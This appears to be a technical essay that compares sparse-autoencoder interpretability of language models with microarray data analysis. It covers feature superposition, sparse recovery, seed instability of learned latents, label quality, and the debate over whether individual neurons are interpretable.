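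Irizarry and colleagues therefore proposed a method that ignores the mismatches, the robust multi-array average (RMA). It still has to deal with background light. If stray binding adds 100 units on two chips and a gene's signal doubles from 50 to 100, the readings rise only from 150 to 200. RMA treats every perfect-match reading as signal plus background. It assumes a bell curve for the background and an exponential distribution for the signal, and replaces each reading with the average signal that these assumptions imply. After putting the chips on a common scale, it takes logarithms to base 2 and fits, for each gene,

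Y_ij = μ_i + α_j + ε_ij

where Y_ij is the adjusted reading of array probe *j* on chip *i*, μ_i is the gene's activity on that chip, α_j is how strongly that array probe binds, and ε_ij is random error. If two array probes for a gene read 8 and 10 on one chip and 9 and 11 on another, the method attributes the constant gap of 2 to the array probes and the rise of 1 to the gene, whose mRNA has doubled.

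In one test, two sets of three chips had the same RNA except for 11 added fragments, whose concentrations differed at least threefold between the sets. Irizarry and colleagues ranked all the genes on the chip by apparent change. Under RMA, ten of the 11 fragments took the top ten places. The same ten ranked between 6th and 4,598th under the company's original method, and between 1st and 102nd under its newer method. None of the methods detected the eleventh fragment.

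RMA reduces noise, but it does not remove cross-hybridisation between particular genes, because it assumes one background distribution for the whole chip. An array probe that also binds a related gene still reads too high whenever that gene is active. RMA's fit resists outliers, so one such array probe among 16 does little harm, but several would. Other methods estimate stray binding from each array probe's sequence. One is gcrma, which *Preferred analysis methods for Affymetrix GeneChips* compares with other methods.

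### Interference between features

In a neural network, cross-talk follows from the geometry of the features. Suppose that an activation h is the sum of the active features' directions w_j, each of length 1 and multiplied by its strength x_j. A detector that takes the dot product of h with direction w_i then reads

w_i · h = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} x_j cos θ_ij

where θ_ij is the angle between directions *i* and *j*. The first term is the feature that the detector is meant to read. The sum is interference from all the other active features, and it is zero only if their directions are perpendicular to w_i or their contributions happen to cancel.

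Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-3-8B's activations, are almost perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero and is typically about 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or 0.016, above or below it. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their contributions to a detector's output partly cancel, and the total is typically √100 × 1/64, or about 0.16. If their contributions all had the same sign, the total would be 100/64, or about 1.6, which is more than the detector's own feature contributes at strength 1.

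A threshold removes much of this noise. In an SAE, the constant b_enc and the function σ apply the threshold by setting low readings to zero. A detector reads about 0 when its feature is absent and about 1 when it is present, with noise of 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 is only 3.2 times the typical noise, and about 7 in 10,000 readings on a bell curve lie above that. Across 131,072 latents, this gives about 90 false detections, almost as many as the 100 real features. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the false detections to fewer than one on average, but it also loses about three of the real features. With 25 active features instead of 100, the noise falls to 0.08, and a threshold of 0.5 produces practically no errors.

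In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved limits on how many features can be active before a threshold fails, assuming that every feature is either off or on at strength 1. Suppose that *k* features are active and every cosine is either 1/64 or −1/64. An absent feature can then read as high as *k*/64, and a present one as low as 1 − (*k* − 1)/64. A threshold can separate the two only if the first number is smaller than the second, so *k* can be at most 32.

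Most combinations of features are easier to handle than the worst case. Ivanitskiy and colleagues showed that the limit on active features grows almost in proportion to the number of dimensions for random combinations, but only with the square root of that number in the worst case. The difference is still small in 4,096 dimensions, where the bell-curve calculation above allows about 40 active features for a 95 percent chance of no mistakes across the whole panel of 131,072 latents. In 16,384 dimensions it allows about 170, while the worst-case limit is 64.

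Thresholds are less effective because real features vary in strength. A feature at strength 40 adds about 0.6 to the reading of a detector whose cosine with it is 1/64, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.5, but a real feature at strength 0.3 stays below that threshold.

Related features are a bigger problem because their directions aren't random. If the directions for French and Spanish had a cosine of 0.6, ordinary French text would set off the Spanish detector without help from any other feature. Such overlap is probably useful to the network because the two languages have similar grammar and many similar words, and a shared component lets later layers treat them alike where that helps.

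Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the overlap in an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open language model whose activations have 768 numbers. They took the 80 latents that scored highest on the same activation and, in effect, added up the squares of each latent's cosines with the other 79. Random directions would give a sum of about 79/768, or 0.10, while the SAE's latents averaged 0.18. A single neighbour with a cosine of about 0.3 would account for the excess, and a typical random cosine in that space is only 0.04. The average can't show whether the excess comes from one close neighbour or from many that are slightly closer than random, and one close neighbour is worse for a threshold.

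### Microarrays that mix on purpose

If a spot responds to several targets in a known way, its reading still carries information about all of them. Dai, Sheikh and colleagues (2008), in *Compressive Sensing DNA Microarrays*, designed a chip around this idea. They wanted to identify microbes in samples of air, water or soil. Thousands of species might be present, but any one sample contains only a few, so most spots on an ordinary array would stay dark. On their chip, each spot binds DNA from several organisms, and each organism binds to its own combination of spots. In symbols,

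y = Φx + noise

where y lists the brightness of the *m* spots, x lists the concentrations of the *n* possible targets, and Φ, the mixing matrix, records how strongly each spot binds each target. There are far fewer spots than targets, so many different lists x would produce the same y. The method relies on x being sparse, which means that almost all its entries are zero.

Their smallest design uses three array probes to cover seven targets, each a stretch of DNA 55 bases long from a different single-celled organism. The pattern comes from the Hamming code, which engineers use to correct errors in digital messages. Three of the targets bind to one probe each, three bind to two probes, and one binds to all three. If probes 1 and 2 are equally bright and probe 3 is dark, the sample might contain the target that binds to just those two, or equal amounts of the target that binds only to probe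 1 and the target that binds only to probe 2. The readings are the same in both cases, so this design works only if no more than one target is present.

The chemistry is harder than the algebra, because one strand has to bind several different targets about equally well without binding the others. Dai and colleagues tested six array probes against three targets in the laboratory and concluded that a probe should match each intended target in at least 80 percent of positions over 20 or more bases, and should not match any other target perfectly over more than seven bases in a row. Their program starts from random strands and scores each possible change of base by its effect on all the targets. It then chooses changes partly at random, because otherwise it could switch the same base back and forth forever.

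An algorithm called belief propagation estimates each target's concentration from the brightness of the spots that target binds to, updating the estimates repeatedly. It also allows for saturation, which occurs when there is more DNA than a spot can bind and its brightness levels off. In simulations with 200 possible targets, a tenth of them present, correcting for saturation reduced the error. The laboratory work tested only the binding rule, and the simulations tested only the estimation of concentrations, so there is little evidence that the complete chip works.

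The general approach is still in use. BioCentury's *Random math* (2016) describes an assay from Rice University that uses a small set of random DNA strands to detect almost any pathogen. In *Compressed sensing expands the multiplexity of imaging mass cytometry*, researchers gave each antibody its own combination of isotope labels so they could image more proteins than their instrument has channels.

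A layer of neurons is more like this kind of chip than an ordinary microarray. Under superposition, each neuron responds to several features and each feature affects many neurons, but only a few features are active at once. The activation corresponds to y, the features' directions are the columns of Φ, and their strengths are the entries of x. A spot on the mixed chip therefore corresponds to a neuron, while a spot on an ordinary array corresponds to a latent. The SAE corresponds to the recovery algorithm.

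Dai and colleagues, however, knew Φ because they chose it in advance, and they could check it by putting one target at a time on the chip and seeing which spots lit up. Nobody can give a language model an input with only one feature, because any text activates many. The SAE has to learn both the directions and the strengths of the features from the activations alone.

### What sparse recovery requires

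Even with a known mixing matrix, the sparse answer is not always unique. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses a condition based on the matrix's spark, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that they sum to zero under some weights that are not all zero. If the spark is greater than 2*k*, no two different lists with at most *k* nonzero entries can produce the same reading. Otherwise, the difference between the two lists would give a reading of zero. That difference has at most 2*k* nonzero entries, so some set of 2*k* or fewer columns would be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out.

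On the chip with three spots, the column for the target that binds to spots 1 and 2 is the sum of the columns for the target that binds only to spot 1 and the target that binds only to spot 2. These three columns are dependent, so the spark is 3 and *k* can only be 1, as in the example of the two bright spots. In general, a matrix with *m* rows has a spark of at most *m* + 1, so a chip needs at least two spots for every target that may be present at once.

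By this standard, 4,096 neurons could represent up to 2,048 active features without ambiguity, many more than a simple threshold can handle. But the condition guarantees only that a single sparse answer exists, and gives no practical way to find it. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained have 4,096 directions with 40 active at a time, which leaves about 10⁹⁶ combinations to try.

A practical method is to take, among all the lists that reproduce the reading, the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) credits David Donoho, Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao with working out, in the early 2000s, when this finds the sparse answer. One sufficient condition is the restricted isometry property:

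(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Φx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

This must hold for every sufficiently sparse x, with a small δ, which means that the columns in any small set are nearly perpendicular to each other. Closely related features are most likely to violate this condition, and checking it directly would again require testing an enormous number of combinations.

A standard SAE is also cruder than these algorithms, because it scores all its latents once and keeps the highest. In the toy example from the first section, the activation was (3, 4, 1) and the four directions scored 3, 4, 1 and 5. If σ keeps two latents instead of one, it keeps the scores of 5 and 4. The decoder then produces (3, 8, 0), which is worse than keeping only one latent, because both latents contribute 4 to the second entry. An algorithm called matching pursuit first takes the latent that scored 5 and subtracts its contribution, (3, 4, 0),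 leaving (0, 0, 1). The third latent matches this remainder exactly, so two latents reproduce the activation without error.

A trained encoder can learn to correct for some of this overlap, but it is still limited. Nelson and colleagues gave an SAE an encoder that revises its output over five rounds. On artificial data made from random directions, the average squared error fell from 0.318 to 0.001. On Pythia's activations, it fell only from 0.179 to 0.148, so the better encoder solved just a small part of the problem in a real network.

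Part of the remaining problem probably comes from not knowing the mixing matrix. Learning the matrix and the sparse lists together is called dictionary learning, and some mistakes in it don't increase the reconstruction error. If two features always occur together at equal strength, a dictionary with one latent for their sum reproduces the activations as well as a dictionary with two separate latents. It also uses fewer latents, so training will tend to produce it. Dai and colleagues would avoid this problem even with two microbes that always live together, because they could still test each one's DNA separately.

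Dictionary learning has guarantees, but they need more assumptions. Nelson and colleagues proved that two SAEs will learn nearly the same latents if both have a very small reconstruction error, the latents that occur together are nearly perpendicular, and the data contain enough different combinations of latents. The third condition rules out pairs that always occur together. Delisle and Tan's measurements showed that current SAEs are far from meeting the first. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that one much-discussed theorem about recovering features assumes as many features as dimensions, so it doesn't cover superposition.

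Nelson and colleagues also proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders with the same dictionary can reconstruct the activations equally well but switch on different latents. This may be part of why SAEs trained on the same model disagree.

### Texts that resemble the concept but lack it

Without the mixing matrix, a researcher can still test a detector by choosing texts carefully. For instance, a latent that seems to respond to step-by-step reasoning may actually respond to words that are common in it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of "wait", which often appears when a model reconsiders a step and seldom appears in other text. A latent that responds only to "wait" would separate reasoning from other text well, and a researcher who saw only the scores might label it "reasoning".

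The counterpart of a mismatch control is a text that keeps the words suspected of triggering the detector but lacks the concept, often called a hard negative. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes such controls for SAE latents that seem to detect reasoning. The control passages put words that had activated the latents into ordinary content with no multi-step reasoning. A second set of passages keeps the reasoning and the general topic but removes all the cue words and their close equivalents. A detector for the words should respond to the first set, and a detector for the reasoning to the second. The researchers kept the latents and their thresholds fixed across all the texts, so they could not adjust a detector to pass the test.

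In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) studied what happens when a model is told not to mention something. They fitted linear probes for 17 kinds of concept to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using 408 positive examples, 408 matched negatives and 170 hard negatives. For "white bear", one positive example describes a white bear walking across a frozen landscape, a matched negative describes a seal resting beside a frozen shoreline, and a hard negative reads "A large animal moved through the snow."

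When the probes read the last token of each text, they classified 78 percent of held-out examples correctly on average. This figure combines all the examples, so it doesn't show how often the probes misclassified the hard negatives. At the layer with the largest effect, the average probe output was 0.67 when the prompt told the model to avoid the concept and 0.39 when the prompt didn't mention it. The 0.39 is a high background, but some of it may reflect real activity related to the concept. The prompt for "white bear" asked for a description of an arctic environment, which could easily evoke polar bears, and across all the concepts, the model mentioned the concept unprompted in 10 percent of its answers.

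The instruction to avoid a concept also contains its name, so the probes might have detected only the name. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore replaced it with a description, such as a large white mammal living in arctic regions. The probes' average output was still 0.60, so they probably weren't just matching words. This result doesn't show that the ban itself keeps the concept active, because the description would activate the concept of a polar bear in any prompt.

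One of their hard negatives has the same weakness as the Affymetrix mismatch. It describes an "arctic predator" searching near the shoreline, which could well be a polar bear. The researchers' list of indirect descriptions for "white bear" includes a predator associated with sea ice. A probe that responds to the shoreline sentence may be right, and training it not to respond could make it miss part of the concept. But a sentence about snow on an empty ice field is so different from a description of a polar bear that even a poor probe might pass the test.

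The experience with mismatches is also a reason not to subtract a hard negative's reading automatically. The computer adds no measurement noise, but subtraction still removes signal whenever the hard negative contains some of the concept. It is safer to use hard negatives to test the detector's label, preferably several that vary in how closely they relate to the concept. If the white-bear probe responds to polar bears, arctic foxes and seals but not to camels, "arctic animal" is a better label for it.

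## Whether a feature keeps its identity and its label

A better label for a detector is useful only if other people can find the same detector. This is easy on a microarray, because the manufacturer decides in advance which DNA strand goes in each position. An SAE learns its directions during training, and researchers label them afterward, so both the directions and the labels can change even if the network doesn't.

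Publishing a dictionary solves part of this problem. Everyone who downloads Gemma Scope gets the same latents in the same order, just as every laboratory that buys a particular chip gets the same spots. But if another SAE trained on the same activations has different latents, it is hard to argue that either dictionary lists the features the network uses.

### Two dictionaries from the same activations

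SAE training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed, and counted how many latents in one SAE had a counterpart in another.

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing up their latents first. The Hungarian algorithm found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each pairing. On one block of neurons in Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30 percent of them. On a block in the much smaller Pythia-160M, SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42 percent.

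A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, even the closest of 32,768 random directions would usually have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent. But 0.7 isn't a strict standard for calling two detectors the same, because it allows an angle of about 46 degrees, at which one direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length (0.7² = 0.49).

Training more SAEs still leaves many latents without a match. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

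Gerasimov and colleagues got a much higher figure for the SAEs on GPT-2 described earlier. They trained 96 of them on layer 7. For each latent *i* in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it:

p_i = (number of other SAEs with a match for latent *i*) / 95

A latent with matches in 76 of the others has a p_i of 0.8. The average over all latents was about 0.75.

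That average is also the average share of latents with a match when one SAE is compared with another, so it measures roughly the same thing as the 30 percent. The conditions, however, were very different:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Latents per SAE | about 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Where the SAE reads | a block of neurons within a layer | the activation passed from layer to layer |
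| Directions that must match | encoder and decoder | decoder only |
| Pairing | one-to-one | nearest latent, which others may share |

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs tend to overlap less when the model or the dictionary is larger, so size probably explains some of the gap. The pairing rule probably explains little, because both groups tried the other's way of pairing and got almost the same matches. Paulo and Belrose also found that in GPT-2 and another small model, SmolLM, the latents for blocks of neurons overlapped more than those for the activation passed between layers. This wasn't the case in Pythia, so the effect of where the SAE is applied depends on the model. The two figures aren't enough to conclude that SAEs became more repeatable between 2025 and 2026.

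### What the unstable latents have in common

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent were stable and 10 percent unstable. They write that relatively few latents lie in the middle, but these figures leave about 38 percent there, so the latents don't divide cleanly into the two groups.

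Reconstruction quality and GPT-2's next-token predictions depend mostly on the stable latents. Unstable latents were active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and tended to have lower values when active. To make the comparison fair, the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing many unstable latents hardly changed reconstruction quality, while removing far fewer stable latents damaged it considerably. GPT-2's ability to predict the next token showed the same pattern when the researchers replaced the real activation with the reconstruction.

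This is reassuring for someone who wants an accurate summary of a typical text. But both measures are averages, so they could miss an unstable latent that matters only for rare behaviour.

As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent.

The directions of the unstable latents are not random. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents in one SAE from their directions alone, and it worked about as well on another SAE. The unstable latents also occupied a smaller part of the space than the stable ones, and the main directions of that part in one SAE closely approximated the same part in another. But its effective dimension is still around 60 percent of that of the whole space, and any two parts that large would overlap a good deal by chance, so the classifier is the more convincing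 evidence.

A small example shows how a region can recur when its latents don't. Suppose one SAE has latents with the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)

and another has

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3).

Each set consists of three perpendicular directions of length 1, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, which is just below 0.7, so the two SAEs share no features under the matching rule.

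To test whether training produces this effect, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. They gave 80 of the features generic directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane, where neighbouring directions are on average only 18 degrees apart. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered roughly the same plane. Crowded, closely related features are therefore enough to cause instability, but the experiment doesn't show that they cause all of it in GPT-2, as the researchers acknowledge.

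A researcher could report the region instead of the individual latents, which is more repeatable but vaguer. A microarray that could show only that some combination of twenty related genes had changed would still be useful, but not for choosing a drug target.

### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of a dictionary also changes its latents. A small SAE might have one latent for legal citations, while a larger one has separate latents for court names, case numbers and abbreviated country names. This is called feature splitting. Both levels of detail are reasonable, but splitting makes the number of latents for a topic a poor measure of how many features the network has for it.

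Feature absorption is more troublesome. Paulo and Belrose give an example from earlier work in which an SAE has a general latent for words that start with L and a specific latent for the token "lion". The general latent may be inactive on "lion", even though the word starts with L.

Training has a reason to produce this. Let *a* be the direction for "starts with L" and *b* the direction for everything else about "lion", perpendicular to each other and both of length 1. If the network represents both at strength 1, the activation is

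h = a + b

An SAE with latents for *a* and *b* needs two active latents to rebuild h. If the "lion" latent instead learns the direction of a + b, it can rebuild h alone, which is better when training limits the number of active latents. The encoder can keep the general latent silent by using a − b as its row in W_enc. The dot product with "lion" is then

(a − b) · (a + b) = 1 − 1 = 0

while another L word, which contains *a* but not *b*, still gives 1.

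Every word in the general latent's active examples starts with L, so the label looks correct. The gap shows up only in texts where the latent should have been active but wasn't. Microarrays don't have this problem, because adding a spot for one version of a gene's mRNA doesn't make the original spot go dark whenever that version is present.

Absorption probably isn't the main cause of disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training increases absorption, but in their experiments, SAEs trained for longer agreed more. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test was designed for SAEs that read a different part of the network.

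### Making dictionaries more repeatable

The choice of SAE has a large effect on stability. These are the results from Gerasimov and colleagues for four types on the same layer of GPT-2, with similar numbers of active latents:

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on large values | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
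| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active latents, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. JumpReLU looks like the best compromise here. With 93 active latents, it explained as much variance as a TopK SAE with 80, and 3.8 percent of its latents were unstable, compared with 11.8 percent for the TopK SAE.

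Stability alone is a poor target, though. An SAE that found only the few hundred most common features every time would score very well. The ReLU type is the most stable in the table and the worst at reconstruction.

Another approach is to train two SAEs with different seeds at the same time and force them to agree. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier researchers who improved TopK SAEs this way. The agreement is then not independent evidence that the latents are real, because the training forced it. Training can also produce agreement unintentionally. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and they suspect this explains another group's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers.

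Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining direction reappeared across seeds. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 directions that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, whereas one built from the directions that reappeared least often did much worse. The method needed only a modest number of source SAEs. But the brief training made some of the directions less repeatable, which suggests that a few seed-dependent directions are useful for reconstruction.

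The method discards any latent that only one SAE found, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a complete panel. Some of the discarded latents are easy to interpret, so a researcher searching for something unusual might do better to keep every latent and record how often each direction reappeared.

### Labels written by a language model

131,000 latents are too many to label by hand, so researchers usually have language models write the labels. One model receives passages in which a latent was active and describes what they have in common. Another receives the description and new passages, and predicts which passages activate the latent. The detection score measures how accurate these predictions are.

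Paulo and Belrose scored the labels for two of their Pythia SAEs on 100 active and 100 inactive passages per latent. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Guessing would be right half the time, so many of these labels are weak.

A good label score doesn't show that a latent will reappear in another SAE either. One latent's label, abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored about 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE was labeled as short strings of characters inside longer words, and the average cosine between the two latents was only 0.10. Somebody who trained only the other SAE might never have learned that the network distinguishes these citations.

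The labels of stable and unstable latents differ on average. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the labels for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones. Labels for stable latents more often described phrases and broader meanings. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their labels alone with an accuracy of 0.88. When a researcher has enough compute to train only one SAE, this method could flag latents that may be unstable, with little extra computation.

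Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random parameters. Some of the latents still got high detection scores, probably because even a random network gives different words different activations, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe. Across a wide range of cosine thresholds, though, the share of stable latents collapsed in the random network but stayed large in the trained one.

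Detection scores also depend on which inactive passages are used. Randomly chosen passages may not include the word "lion", so a label such as "starts with L" can score well even if the latent fails to fire on that word, and the test misses this absorption. Random passages also miss labels that name a concept when the latent responds to a cue word, an error that hard negatives would catch. The test should also include passages that fit the label but don't activate the latent.

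### How secure the array's addresses were

The DNA strand at a microarray spot, called a probe, stays the same, but its gene label can change as biologists learn more about the genome. Manufacturers designed many probes for human genes when the genome sequence was still incomplete. Later versions of the sequence could show that a probe matched a different gene, several genes, or no known gene. Laboratories then had to relabel spots they had already measured.

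Suppose a microarray has 16 probes for a gene. Eleven show a doubling, which is +1 on a log2 scale, and five show no change. The average is 11/16, or about 0.69, which corresponds to a 1.6-fold rise. If a newer genome assembly shows that the five belong to another gene, the average of the remaining 11 is 1, a full doubling. With a twofold cut-off, the gene now counts as having responded, without any new measurements.

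Biologists can make this correction years later because they know each array probe's sequence and can search for it in any new version of the genome. Researchers can't look up a latent's direction this way. If they doubt its label, they have to run more text through the network and look at the responses again. This takes little computation, but they have no equivalent of the genome to check the answer against.

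Arrays from different manufacturers could also disagree about the same RNA. Manufacturers often based their array probes for a gene on different parts of its sequence, so the probes might pick up different versions of its mRNA and different unintended strands. Laboratories also prepared samples and processed scans differently. Shared procedures can remove the differences in handling but not those in probe sequence. To measure how much disagreement remained, the US Food and Drug Administration led the MicroArray Quality Control project (MAQC), in which many laboratories measured the same RNA samples on several kinds of array. Comparing SAEs on the same activations is similar in design, but two SAEs have no agreed list of targets, whereas two manufacturers' array probes for one gene have a known target in common.

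Biologists also agreed on what a published experiment had to disclose. Their standard, Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME), dates from 2001, and many journals made it a condition of publication. A similar standard for dictionaries might look like this:

| MIAME asks for | A report on a dictionary could give |
|---|---|
| The sequence or gene at each spot | The full encoder and decoder tables, with each latent's label, the model or person that wrote it, and its score on new texts and hard negatives |
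| A description of the samples | The exact version of the network, the layer, and the training text |
| Laboratory protocols | The type of SAE, its size, the number of active latents, the seed, and any rescaling of the activations |
| The experimental design | How many SAEs the researchers trained, and the rule and threshold they used to match latents |
| Raw data | The activations, or the code and text needed to compute them again |
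| Processed data | How often each latent is active, how often it reappears across seeds, and the variance missed outside the dominant direction |

The reappearance rate is probably the most useful addition, because it would show readers whether a claim about latent 5,012 concerns a feature that appears in most SAEs or in only one. The rate can only be interpreted alongside the matching rule, as the gap between 30 and 75 percent shows.

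### Neurons as fixed positions

A network's own neurons avoid the seed problem, because reading them doesn't require training a second network. Neuron 5,012 in layer 20 is the same neuron for everyone who has the model. The usual objection to reading neurons is polysemanticity, but Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers, including Cammarata, largely misread the evidence for it.

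Cammarata works at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the insides of neural networks. He helped to find some of the first examples of polysemanticity in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. The usual explanation was superposition, meaning that the network had run out of neurons and put unrelated concepts in the same ones.

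Cammarata now attributes the confusing neurons to the network's design and the weakness of the tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had broader neurons, such as a single neuron for cars where a larger network had neurons for many kinds of car. They did not have the most confusing neurons, as we would expect if lack of space forced unrelated concepts together. This is a good test of the superposition explanation for that network, but image recognition is a much narrower task than writing text.

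A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and each sign, or pole, may have its own meaning. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

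Whether a neuron seems to mix several jobs depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its original meaning. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An observer who saw only the final neuron might call these unrelated. But almost any two things are connected somehow, and a researcher who knows the answer in advance can usually find a connection. Cammarata says the figure changes with the threshold for weak activations and the definition of "one thing", and treats it as a rough guide.

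A fairer test fixes the description first and then uses it to predict something. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues did this for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons after running experiments on them. Using only a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Text written to fit the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

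As explained above, random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues had a language model simulate the neuron's values token by token, then put those values into the network in place of the real ones. This undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. The figure applies where the neuron is strongly active. They argue that strong activations matter most, and report that removing the weakest 92.2 percent raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

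inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how far this last result extends. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's blocks of neurons, called experts. Tigges and colleagues left one expert that handles every token untouched. Once inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons that the model kept rose from 7.8 to about 18 percent, or 12 percent with a better way of choosing them.

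inneratom-ai also measured 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 percent rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number still went up. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent between the smallest and the largest model, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But it matters a great deal for anyone who wants a readable profile. Even though the 286,000 neurons are spread over all the model's layers, that is far more than the 64 or so active latents per layer of a typical SAE.

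Other researchers have objected to the essay as a whole. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the overall picture.

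Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Knowing what activates a neuron doesn't explain how it works with hundreds of thousands of others to produce an answer. The yeast array left a similar gap, because many of the genes it identified had no known function.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, SAEs may still be necessary elsewhere in the network. Within each layer, a block of neurons reads the activation and adds its result to that activation, which carries information from layer to layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most of the SAEs described so far read it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the network to compress features in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere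 would cause too much interference. On this view, the network's computations have fixed positions in its neurons, but the information passed between neurons isn't tied to particular entries of the residual stream.

Neurons have fixed positions in a model, so researchers could share labels for them more easily. One group could describe a neuron and another could correct the description without either needing the other's SAE. Goodfire has already published an atlas of neurons. The labels would still come from observed behaviour and would apply to only one model. Another model trained from scratch would have different neurons, so researchers would have to match them to the old ones or start the atlas again.

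## Comparing a reading with a reference condition

Even when a detector has a fixed position and a reliable label, a researcher can't tell whether a spot brightness of 3,000 or a latent value of 5 is high without knowing what the same detector reads in another condition. Biologists put a lot of work into making such comparisons fair, and some of that work is necessary for neural networks too.

### The scale of a single detector

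The unknown factor k_i, which prevents us from comparing the brightness of different spots, comes partly from the printing. Smyth and Speed (2003) explain in *Normalization of cDNA Microarray Data* that DNA purity varies between preparation batches, so spots effectively hold different amounts of DNA. On one of their arrays, spots from different batches clearly differed in brightness but hardly differed in their ratios of red to green. Taking the ratio doesn't cancel such differences perfectly, though. On an array from another experiment, the spots whose DNA came from a different collection had higher ratios than the rest, and the researchers had to correct for this separately.

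A latent's scale is partly arbitrary because its contribution to the reconstruction is its value times its decoder direction. Doubling the latent's row in W_enc and its constant in b_enc doubles its value, and halving its decoder direction then leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A value of 6 with a direction of length 1 therefore contributes the same amount as a value of 3 with a direction of length 2.

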